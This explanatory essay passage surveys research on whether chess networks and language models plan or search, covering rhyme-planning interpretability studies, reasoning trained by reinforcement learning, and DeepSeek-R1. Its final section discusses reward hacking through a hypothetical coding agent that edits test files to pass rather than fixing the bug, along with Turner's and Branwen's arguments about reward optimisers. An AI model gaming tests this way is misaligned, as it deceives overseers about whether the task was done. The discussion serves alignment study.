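The team also found that an attention head in the twelfth layer often carried information from the later move's square to the first move's. Blocking that single connection reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple probe could predict the player's later move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

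This is good evidence that the network considers a future move when choosing the current one, at least in difficult tactical positions. It is weaker evidence of search, because Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compared several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the network considers alternative lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that learned priors can override look-ahead when the network chooses a move.

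Leela's look-ahead may come from training on the results of search, which the Sokoban agents didn't do. Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, whose network learns to predict the move probabilities produced by MCTS. To predict them well, a network has to approximate the results of looking ahead. It can't simply copy the search procedure, because the training targets contain only the resulting probabilities, not the search tree. RLHF with PPO, like the Sokoban agents' training, has no targets generated by search, so the much smaller Sokoban networks are the closer comparison.

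## Do language models plan ahead, and does preference training cause it?

Mistakes are usually easier to recover from in writing than in Sokoban, but a writer who ignores a couplet's rhyme until the last word may find that no sensible word fits. Several recent studies have therefore used rhyming couplets to test whether language models look ahead.

"Planning ahead" can mean three things here:

1. The model's activations contain information that predicts text it will write later.
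2. The model uses that information to choose the words leading up to that text.
3. The model considers several continuations, evaluates where each would lead, and chooses among them.

Only comparing continuations is search. A model might settle on a rhyme immediately and write towards it without considering any other.

### Predicting later text from activations

Researchers look for predictive information with probes, the small models that decoded plans from the Sokoban agents. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of 7- and 8-billion-parameter models after they had read a prompt but before they wrote anything. The probes did better than chance at predicting features of the coming response, including its length, which animal a story would be about, and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning.

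These results don't establish that the models planned. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its later tokens, but the model only has to add two each time.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested how far ahead probes can predict ordinary text. Eight tokens ahead, their probes did no better than guessing from how common each token is. In couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but a probe reading the activations at the line break predicted it far better than the probes predicted ordinary text at that distance. So the models carry information about a distant word when the task requires it.

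But if the model attends to the first line's rhyming word while processing the line break, the activations there will contain information about the rhyme even if they don't affect the next line.

### Changing the planned word in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers test whether a model uses some information by changing that information in the model's activations and seeing how the output changes. Steering adds a pattern to the activations at a chosen token, such as the average difference between activations for lines that rhyme with "light" and lines that rhyme with "sing". Activation patching, which Jenner and colleagues used on the chess network, replaces activations with ones from a different input.

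*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports steering experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had trained a transcoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as a large set of features. Most features are zero at any moment, and each ideally responds to a single concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

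When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme changed too, so the model hadn't written most of the line before choosing its last word. The team could also make a line end in an unrelated word, such as "green", by adding that word's feature.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that, across a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. But the Anthropic team found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems. Either the transcoder missed some, or the model doesn't always plan. Because the model and the transcoder are proprietary, nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the full experiment, so later studies have used open models.

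### Planning in larger models

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one. A model reading "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin", and that might cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But it would write "is" first whatever the capital was, so this wouldn't be backward planning.

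They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and to choose "an" the model has to anticipate a word starting with a vowel. The two smallest models always chose "a". Performance improved with size, but only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

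Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find features for words like "accountant" that were active before the model chose the article. Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely when the model had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely when the model had been wrong, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These smaller models seem to have a weak version of the same mechanism.

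A simpler explanation is that the pattern for "accountant" happens to overlap with the pattern that produces "an". To test this, the team changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed. The effect was much weaker, so most of the original effect must pass through intermediate steps, probably including features that promote "a" or "an".

The models planned ahead much less in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger models wrote most of the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending made the model attend back to the first line and retrieve its rhyme. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line did change the final rhyme. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of up to 60%.

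The team then checked whether the rest of the line had changed to suit the new rhyme. They removed the last word and had the steered model supply it again, either after the line it had written under steering or after its original line. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered line doesn't seem to have led up to the rhyme any better than the original. The clearest exceptions were short phrases such as "in the night". In a small minority of couplets, the larger models' features for the final word, such as "night", were active before they wrote the phrase.

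### Why two rhyming studies seem to disagree

Ma and Rui conclude that only one of the 14 models they tested, Gemma-3-27B, relies on rhyme information at the line break. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) conclude that planning is universal in language models with at least 1 billion parameters. Both teams studied the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, including several of the same models.

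Ma and Rui used pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They copied the activations for one token from the second prompt into the model's run on the first, then counted how often the next line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the percentages for five models, with the activations copied at every layer.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
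|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

In Gemma-3-27B, patching one layer at a time showed the rhyme information moving from the last word to the line break. In the early layers, changing the last word's activations redirected the rhyme. Around layer 30 that stopped working well, and changing the line break's activations began to work, with a peak of 63% at layer 33. Five attention heads carried most of this information. The estimate is rough because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78% for the peak, but the other models all scored much lower.

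Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters, steering each at a single token and choosing the layer and position that worked best. Steering at the last word worked in every model. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

So the measurements mostly agree, but the teams disagree about what an effect at the last word means. Maar and colleagues count it as evidence of forward planning, whereas Ma and Rui say that a model showing this effect conditions on the rhyme word as it writes. The difference in method doesn't explain their different conclusions, because Ma and Rui repeated their experiment with steering and got the same pattern.

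Ma and Rui's interpretation of this effect is more convincing. Replacing the last word's activations at every layer is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. Even a model that computed the rhyme only at the end of its own line would then use "fear" instead of "fright" and rhyme with that. The effect therefore shows that the last word's activations determine what the model rhymes with, but not when the model selects a rhyme.

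The line break is more informative because it has no sound. If changing the activations at the line break changes the rhyme, the model must have stored rhyme information there before starting the next line. But a model could also plan without storing anything there, by attending to the first line as it generates each word of the second.

Maar and colleagues found better evidence of planning in the middle of the line. After "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", one model ended its second line with "enduring every trick". When steered towards "-ain", the model tended to write "sun and rain" instead, so the new rhyme had affected several words. To measure this more generally, the team removed the last word of the second line and had the model fill it in without seeing the first line. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, using only the remaining words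 of the second line. For steered lines, they recovered the new rhyme at a similar rate.

This seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's result for couplets, but their test may be less sensitive. Their model was still being steered when it produced the last word, and strong steering could produce the new rhyme whatever came before. Maar and colleagues removed steering's influence on the last word, but their test can't show how early the preparation began. "Enduring sun and" makes "rain" likely even if the model began preparing for it only three words before the end. In Gemma2 9B, the two attention heads that carried most of the rhyme information usually affected word choice only near the end of the line.

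Jacopin's experiments also suggest that small models don't store a plan at the line break. He tested four base models, which have had no instruction tuning, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When he steered Gemma 2 2B towards a word at the line break, the model began the next line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme didn't change. He then replaced all of that model's activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in its rhyming word. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance.

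### Keeping track of other continuations

None of this requires a model to compare alternatives. The closest evidence that models do this comes from Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2026), who looked for information about correct continuations that a model didn't choose in *Internal Planning in Language Models*. They compressed the model's activations into short codes and measured the mutual information between these codes and different continuations, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

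In path-finding puzzles with more than one correct route, researchers compared how much information the model's activations held about a correct branch it hadn't taken with how much they held about an unrelated decoy. A ratio of 1 would mean the activations held no more about the correct branch than about the decoy.

| Model's training | Ratio, short puzzles | Accuracy | Ratio, long puzzles | Accuracy |
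|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Predict several tokens ahead | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the models kept information about routes they didn't take. The signal was much weaker on long puzzles, where looking ahead should matter more. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found that how far ahead the models planned depended on the task. Information about later decisions faded quickly when the models generated text from an artificial grammar, but remained strong in path-finding.

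A model can keep track of a route without evaluating it. If two first steps are both correct, a good next-token predictor should give some probability to each, so it has to recognise both, but it could do this without working out which route is better. Like a probe, mutual information can't show that the model used the information about the route it didn't take.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's "rabbit" and "habit" features also leave open whether the model searches. Both words were available as candidates before the model wrote the line, and suppressing one led it to use the other. This is a kind of choice between alternatives, but the model may simply select the word that goes better with "carrot". To count as search, it would have to represent, at least roughly, the line each word would lead to and use that to decide. In Sokoban, researchers could see a path run into a wall and another replace it,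 but none of these language-model studies found an equivalent.

### What preference training adds

Pretraining could produce planning without RLHF. People write "an" because they are about to write "accountant", so a model that anticipates the noun will predict human text better. The best evidence that this happens is that Maar and colleagues could steer the rhymes of base models as well as instruction-tuned ones. In Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, steering at the line break worked in both versions, so that mechanism must exist before instruction tuning.

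In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on programming problems. They counted a model as planning if it had a feature pointing to a later token, and suppressing that feature early removed the later token and changed both the next token and at least one in between. By this test, the tuned model didn't plan when given the carrot line. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and the features for "habit" mattered only at the last word.

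For the programming comparison, the team took 60 problems that the tuned model solved. They could classify its method on 24 of these, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems.

The base model often planned on the problems it failed, but it planned badly. One problem was to compute the $n$th tetrahedral number, which is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Both versions had features pointing to the "2" in this formula, but the base model also had features pointing to a minus sign, and it wrote $1 + 2(n-1)$. For $n = 3$, that gives 5 instead of 10. When the team suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. In another problem, the tuned model planned to sort a list of digits, while the base model planned to use a function that finds the largest digit.

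Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. Their examples support this for Gemma-2-2B, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because they selected only problems that the tuned model could solve, which guaranteed it a perfect score. The problems that involved planning may also have been harder, in which case the base model would have done worse on them anyway.

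Other comparisons give similar results but are even harder to interpret. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on their planning measures, but they also rhymed better, and all the rhyming measures rose together. A model that attempts rhymes more often will seem better at planning them, even if it isn't.

Dong and colleagues could predict more about the responses of tuned models than of base models. For Qwen2-7B, the rank correlation between predicted and actual response length was 0.85 after tuning and 0.57 before, but for the number of steps in a maths solution, it was 0.82 after and 0.84 before. Tuning may make response length depend more regularly on the prompt, which would help a probe predict it even if the model didn't plan any more than before.

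*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that models trained with RLHF concentrate their probability on a more predictable subset of what the base model would write, and that they consistently produce certain stretches of text, which it calls anchor spans. It suggests that these spans could serve as a blueprint for a long response. But this finding is about what the models write, and a policy could learn to produce the same headings or stock phrases every time because they earn a high reward, without using them to plan the rest.

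None of these studies isolates the effect of PPO, or of RLHF more generally, on planning inside the model. Nainani and colleagues don't say what Gemma's instruction tuning consisted of. If it combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, as InstructGPT's did, comparing the model before and after tuning can't separate their effects.

Reinforcement learning might plausibly encourage planning. During pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is penalized for that one mistake, but the training text then supplies the correct "an" and the model continues from there. In PPO, the policy has to continue from the "a" it wrote. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training models on their own outputs may therefore create more pressure to plan, but they didn't test this. The pressure may also be weak in ordinary preference training, because the policy can often recover,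 for instance by writing "bookkeeper" after "a".

A direct test would be to train one copy of a supervised model with PPO and another with more supervised examples, then run the same steering and patching experiments on both copies and the original. The test would also need to compare models that write equally good couplets, so that better rhyming isn't mistaken for better planning. If the PPO copy prepared for its rhymes earlier than the others, that would be evidence that PPO strengthens planning. A separate experiment would still be needed to find out whether the model had compared several possible lines.

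## Does written reasoning learned by reinforcement amount to search?

A model that writes out its reasoning can write a partial solution, find that it fails, and write another, so it doesn't have to fit a whole search into its activations. Classic RLHF does little to reinforce this, because the reward model scores the reply that a person will read. Developers train reasoning models mainly on problems with checkable answers, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code on tests, and usually gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

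Training a model to reason in writing uses the same family of policy-gradient methods as PPO, often GRPO. The main difference is that the policy may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. The reward depends almost entirely on the answer, but the update changes the probability of every token in the response. If checking a step makes a right answer more likely, responses with checks receive higher rewards on average. Training then makes checking more common, even though nobody rewards it directly.

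### A search in text

Suppose a model has to choose some of the numbers 4, 7, 9 and 12, using each at most once, so that they add up to 20. It might write:

> I'll try 12 first. That leaves 8. Adding 7 leaves 1, and nothing fits. Adding 4 instead leaves 4, which I've already used. So 12 can't be in the answer. Starting with 9 instead leaves 11. Adding 7 leaves 4, and adding 4 leaves 0. The answer is 4, 7 and 9.

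At face value, this is a depth-first search, which follows one option as far as it will go before trying the next. "Try 12" starts a branch, "nothing fits" evaluates it, and "Adding 4 instead" returns to the point where 8 remained. When both ways of continuing fail, the model rejects every solution that contains 12.

The program around the model still samples only one token at a time. Unlike in beam search or MCTS, the model describes several partial solutions in a single text and backtracks by writing about an earlier one. The text also serves as memory, because the network can attend to "That leaves 8" when a later step uses that number.

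The same network generates the branches and evaluates them, so an evaluation error can end the search on a wrong answer. If the model wrote that 12 and 7 make 20, no outside program would correct it.

This would count as decision-time planning under the earlier definition, provided the written evaluations influence what the model does next. But a model could produce the same text without using it. It might work out "4, 7 and 9" while reading the problem, then write a failed attempt first because such text often comes before a right answer.

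### Whether the text does the work

*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), says it remains doubtful whether written reasoning reflects the underlying computation or is a plausible rationalisation after the fact. One test is to edit the text and let the model continue. If someone changes "That leaves 8" to "That leaves 11", a model that relies on the text should add 7 and 4 and answer "12, 7 and 4". A model that still answers "4, 7 and 9" either got the answer elsewhere or detected the mistake, and the text it writes before the answer may show which.

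Training can produce text that looks like look-ahead but doesn't reliably predict what will happen. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) wanted a 2-billion-parameter model to write a forecast before each action, covering what would happen next and how likely its plan was to succeed. They first taught it the format using supervised examples and then reinforcement learning. The model learned to write plausible forecasts, but these were often poorly grounded or misleading, and its stated chances of success were unreliable.

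Forecasting improved only when the team added an earlier training stage, using many records of agents at work, with summaries of what happened later inserted at a sample of the steps. The reinforcement learning that followed also rewarded accurate forecasts. If $q$ is the stated chance of success and $I$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, part of the reward was

$$I - (q - I)^2$$

A forecast of 90% scores 0.99 if the plan succeeds and −0.81 if it fails, while a forecast of 20% scores −0.04 if the plan fails. The model trained with this scoring did better than the team's other training baselines on search and maths tasks. These results come from one small model, but they give good reason not to treat a written forecast as evidence of a real one.

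Rewarding only the final answer allows the same problem, because a response with a bad step gets full reward if its answer is right. But a network can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token, so on problems that need a long chain of dependent steps, it probably has to store intermediate results in the text. Written search is therefore more likely to help produce the answer to a hard puzzle than to a question the model could answer immediately.

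### DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented example of self-correction growing during training is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training it with GRPO, starting from a pretrained model and skipping supervised fine-tuning. The rewards depended only on the correctness of the answer and the format of the response, and nobody gave the model examples of how to correct itself.

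DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses became much longer during training. It increasingly went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

So rewards for right answers can make search-like writing much more common. But the original model must already have given phrases like "wait, that's wrong" some probability, because people write them in the text used for pretraining. Counting these phrases also doesn't show how often rechecking caught a real mistake.

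DeepSeek-R1, the version intended for general use, had more varied training. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so the team collected thousands of readable examples before applying reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, describes the later stages, in which the team selected good responses from the model, fine-tuned on about 800,000 samples, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning that added rewards for human preferences. R1 scored 79.8% on the maths benchmark, according to Nature Asia, only slightly more than R1-Zero.

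The team also tried to build a search explicitly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the original preprint, lists MCTS among its unsuccessful attempts. The model divided its solutions into marked steps, and a value network guided a tree search through them. The team then trained both networks on the results and planned to repeat the process, much as AlphaZero does. It ran into two problems:

- Text has far more possible continuations than chess. The team limited how many times the search could extend each node, but this could leave the model stuck with solutions that were only locally good.
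- The value network guides every step, so its mistakes directly affect what the search produces. Training one to judge small steps of reasoning proved difficult, which made it hard for each round to improve on the last.

The DeepSeek-R1 preprint reports that MCTS can help at inference when paired with a value network that already works, but that using search to improve the model repeatedly was difficult. TreeRL and DeepSearch have since made modest gains by using search trees in training, so DeepSeek's failure doesn't show that the approach can't work. Because of that failure, though, R1 was trained on independently sampled responses without a search tree, and it learned to try several approaches from that training.

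### Finding paths without searching

Solving planning problems doesn't necessarily require a search, even a written one. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied this with a one-layer transformer, which is small enough to analyse mathematically. They generated a graph of 100 nodes, with a 15% chance of a one-way link between any two, and trained the model to list the nodes along a valid path from a given start to a given target.

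The team first trained the model on ten random paths for each of about 20% of the connected pairs, then applied a policy gradient. A response earned 1 if the whole path was valid and 0 otherwise. With no KL term, the loss for a batch of paths $u$ is

$$\ell = -\sum_u R(u) \sum_m \log \pi_\theta(u_{m+1} \mid u_1, \dots, u_m)$$

where $R(u)$ is the reward and $u_m$ is the $m$th token, with the given start and target included in the context. Every invalid path has a reward of zero and drops out. What remains is the ordinary supervised loss on the valid paths, so each update is the same as imitating the model's own successes.

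Reinforcement learning has an advantage over ordinary supervised training because it keeps generating new paths, some of which weren't in the original data. Wang and colleagues prove that a model trained to the optimum on a fixed dataset reproduces how often each next node appeared for a given current node and target. In the experiment, further supervised training on the old paths steadily lowered accuracy on unseen pairs, while the policy gradient raised it.

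But the model's paths also became less varied. The team sampled 100 paths for each pair and counted the different correct ones. Without a KL term, the count kept falling after training accuracy reached 100%, until the model produced only one path per pair. Accuracy on unseen pairs then started to fall too.

This can happen even though every correct route earns the same reward. Suppose a model takes each of two correct routes half the time, and six of its next ten samples happen to use the first. Imitating those samples makes the first route slightly more probable, and the next batch comes from the changed model. On average the two routes gain equally, but nothing restores the balance after a chance difference, so the model eventually uses one route almost every time.

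A KL penalty counteracts this drift but lowers training accuracy somewhat. The solution with the penalty has the same exponential form as the RLHF optimum. A baseline would also help. In GRPO, once every sampled path for a pair is correct, all the advantages are zero and the drift for that pair stops. The proof of collapse covers a plain policy gradient with no baseline, so it doesn't apply directly to every method developers use.

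The model in these experiments doesn't seem to search. The next node it picks depends almost entirely on the current node and the target, and the analysis describes it as combining two stored tables. One records which nodes are directly linked, and the other records which nodes can reach the target. At each step the model picks a node that is linked to the current one and can reach the target. It never tries a route and abandons it, because training has already stored the information that a search would have to find.

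Wang and colleagues also tested their account on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about moving stacked blocks one at a time. Four blocks can be arranged in 73 ways, and they treated each arrangement as a node in a graph, with a link for each legal move. They trained a model on 50,000 paths with supervised learning, then used reinforcement learning. After policy-gradient training, the model's weights represented the legal moves more accurately than after supervised training alone. Q-learning, which trains the network to predict future reward, recovered the legal moves almost completely.

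This is a narrow check. All pairs of arrangements appeared in training, and the team measured the learned links rather than success on new puzzles. They also replaced the puzzle's verbal descriptions with one token per arrangement, so the result is little evidence of how a large language model solves Blocksworld in words.

### New strategies, or old ones made more likely

If reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more common, a reasoning model's search must already have been present in the pretrained model. Researchers have argued about this mostly in terms of pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

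$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a pretrained model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does much better than its base model with one attempt, but much worse with 256. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of reversal in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* In Clay and colleagues' summary, trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models caught up as the number of attempts grew. Yue's team concluded that this training mostly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce.

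Tuyls and colleagues found a similar pattern with ordinary GRPO. It raised pass@k for small $k$, but needed an exploration bonus to match or beat the base model at large $k$. So the loss of variety may come from how developers run the training, and may be avoidable.

Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only 100 maths prompts, with random rewards unrelated to its answers, and its maths accuracy rose. The rewards contained no information about maths, so the improvement must have come from abilities the model already had. The same training cut an OLMo 3 model's accuracy on grade-school maths from 86% to about 32%.

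Critics of the reweighting view object to pass@k as a measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this training does encourage correct reasoning. Under pass@k, a base model can get credit for a right answer reached by wrong reasoning, and with enough attempts this happens often. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even 1,024 uniform random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

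Others think that most runs are too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a model for much longer on a wide range of tasks, and periodically reset the reference model so that the KL penalty didn't keep pulling the policy back to its starting point. They reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the base model failed to solve however many attempts it was given.

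The reward's level of detail also matters. Clay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single AIME problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised the success rate to 10.2%. When another language model also gave partial credit for five intermediate results, the rate reached 92.2%, and the trained model's solutions sometimes differed from the reference. The team trained and tested on the same problem, so the result shows that reinforcement can assemble a solution from parts, but not that the model learned a method it could use on other problems.

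### A controlled test

With a large pretrained model, researchers can rarely tell whether a strategy was absent before reinforcement learning or just rare. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by creating all the pretraining data themselves. They invented a grammar with 20 symbols and rules for replacing short strings with single symbols. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", for example, and another "bc" into "a". They pretrained a transformer on long chains of steps that each applied one rule. During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one target symbol within 256 tokens, and it received a reward of 1 if its solution was correctly formatted and ended in that symbol.

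Solutions to the harder problems couldn't fit in 256 tokens if the model applied one rule at a time. It had to skip steps, such as going directly from "bae" to "a" without writing "bc" in between. The pretraining data contained no examples of skipped steps.

With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 18.75% of the problems that were one step too long and 6.25% of those that were two steps too long. It solved none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After GRPO, the model could solve problems in those groups within 16 attempts.

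The team knew every rule, so it could check each step. The model first got better at single-rule steps. Valid shortcuts began to increase around iteration 5,000 and overtook single-rule steps around iteration 12,500. By the end, most of the shortcuts were ones the model had used before. When pretraining contained few chains of consecutive reductions, the shortcuts never became reliable, even if the model had seen just as many individual reductions.

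The team compared GRPO with rejection fine-tuning, which imitates successful responses and discards the rest. Imitation improved faster at first but levelled off, and it produced many more invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain this by the way GRPO uses failures. In a group of $G$ responses with $n$ successes, its push on any feature of a response is proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

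where $k^+$ successes and $k^-$ failures contain the feature. If an invalid shortcut appears in two of four successes and nine of twelve failures, this gives 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the shortcut less common. Imitation copies the two successes that contain it.

This can't be the whole explanation. In the example, the shortcut appears in 69% of all responses but only 50% of the successes, so imitation should make it less common too. Wang and colleagues' result implies that imitating fresh successes and following a plain policy gradient are the same update. Imitation and GRPO could still differ because GRPO's baseline reduces noise, because GRPO gives extra weight to rare successes, or because imitation takes more steps on the same responses.

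The main result held in a pretrained language model, Qwen3-4B, on a task of simplifying logic circuits. The model first learned to remove one logic gate at a time. At that stage, it rarely solved circuits too long for this approach, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, and every solution used at least one valid shortcut. It also correctly applied a shortcut that training had never required, simplifying "X or (Y xor Y)" to "X", on seven of nine circuits.

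This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can create procedures that the starting model would almost never produce. But the problems were hard only because of the length limit, and with more space the starting model might have solved some of them one step at a time. The shortcuts also let the model skip intermediate steps, so they aren't searches. R1-Zero's responses, by contrast, grew longer as it tried and checked more.

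The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Suppose a solution needs three unusual steps, and a model takes each one with an independent probability of 5%. It produces the full solution about once in 8,000 attempts. If training on easier problems rewards the steps separately and raises each probability to 80%, it does so 51% of the time. Training has only made existing steps more likely, but the full solution is new for practical purposes. A model that learns to try and reject options in its text is searching when it answers, whether or not its base model occasionally did so.

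### What carries over to chat models

Preference training with PPO uses the same kind of update, so it also depends on what the model already writes and can also reduce variety. The exact match with supervised learning doesn't carry over, because a reward model gives graded scores instead of 0 or 1 and PPO's advantages can be negative. Graded scores may help a policy move further from its starting behaviour, as partial credit did on the AIME problem, but only if useful changes raise the score.

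The incentive to search is much weaker in classic RLHF. If a model working on a maths problem eventually finds the right answer, its earlier failed attempts only make the response longer. InstructGPT's labellers compared complete replies, and they might rank a reply that shows two wrong approaches below one that goes straight to a plausible answer. Science News makes the related point that human preferences are subjective, while a program can verify answers in maths and code.

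A developer can apply preference training to a model that reasons before it replies by scoring only the reply. In R1's final round of training, *DeepSeek-R1* applied the helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning before it. A policy trained this way could learn to draft and compare replies before choosing one. But R1 had learned to check and revise its work on problems with verifiable answers before this round, so finding the same habit in the finished chat model wouldn't show that preference training produced it.

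## Does the answer settle whether a trained model pursues reward?

Much of the interest in whether PPO implies search comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Suppose a coding agent earned reward in training whenever its program passed a set of tests, and it now has a task where it could either try to fix a bug or edit the test file. An agent with only reinforced habits will probably try to fix the bug, because that earned reward before. An agent that searches for the action with the highest expected reward might estimate a 70% chance of passing if it tries to fix the bug and a 99% chance if it edits the tests. It would then edit the tests, even if it had never done so in training.

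Search can therefore find flaws in the reward that never came up in training. But the agent edits the tests only because it scores its options by reward. If it scored them by whether the bug is gone, the same search would give editing the tests a score of zero. An agent that acts from habit isn't entirely safe either, because if it happened to edit a test file during training and passed, PPO would make it more likely to do so again.

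### What reward does to a policy

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward "is not the optimization target" of policies trained with methods like REINFORCE and PPO. He pointed out that policy gradient methods use reward only to update the weights. In RLHF, for instance, the policy never receives its score as an input. Many people had assumed that an agent trained to maximise reward would pursue it.

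One of his examples is an AI that learns to put trash in a bin because a person presses a reward button each time it succeeds. The computations that led to success were mostly about trash and bins, so the update strengthens those. The AI may later work out that the button causes the updates, but this doesn't give it a reason to press the button. Pressing it might turn the AI into an agent that cares about buttons and leaves the trash where it is, which would be bad by its present goals.

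Training selects for high reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects all do equally well. Turner also thinks evolution is a counterexample to the common argument that selecting for high reward must produce agents that pursue reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and few people make that their main aim.

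Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest reward, but the proofs rely on conditions such as trying every action often enough. RLHF doesn't meet that condition, because the policy samples only a tiny fraction of its possible responses.

Turner calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. This definition depends on what the system chooses, so a system could meet it without searching, or even without representing reward. Turner says that training doesn't produce reward optimisers by default, but he doesn't say they are impossible.

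This is a good argument against the idea that reinforcement learning creates reward-seekers by definition, but it is weaker as a forecast about language models, as Turner has since acknowledged. He had assumed that an agent has no concept of reward early in training, so training would have no thoughts about reward to reinforce. But a language model has already learned about rewards and graders in pretraining. If it reasons about what will satisfy a grader and gets a high score, PPO can make that reasoning more common. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

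### Branwen's reply

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on machine learning, objected that Turner's conclusion fails even for policy gradients. A model-free algorithm can train a network that runs a model-based algorithm, as with the slot-machine network that learned to switch arms while its weights stayed frozen. Evolution likewise produced people who plan, without planning itself. So a training algorithm that doesn't optimise reward might still produce policies that do.

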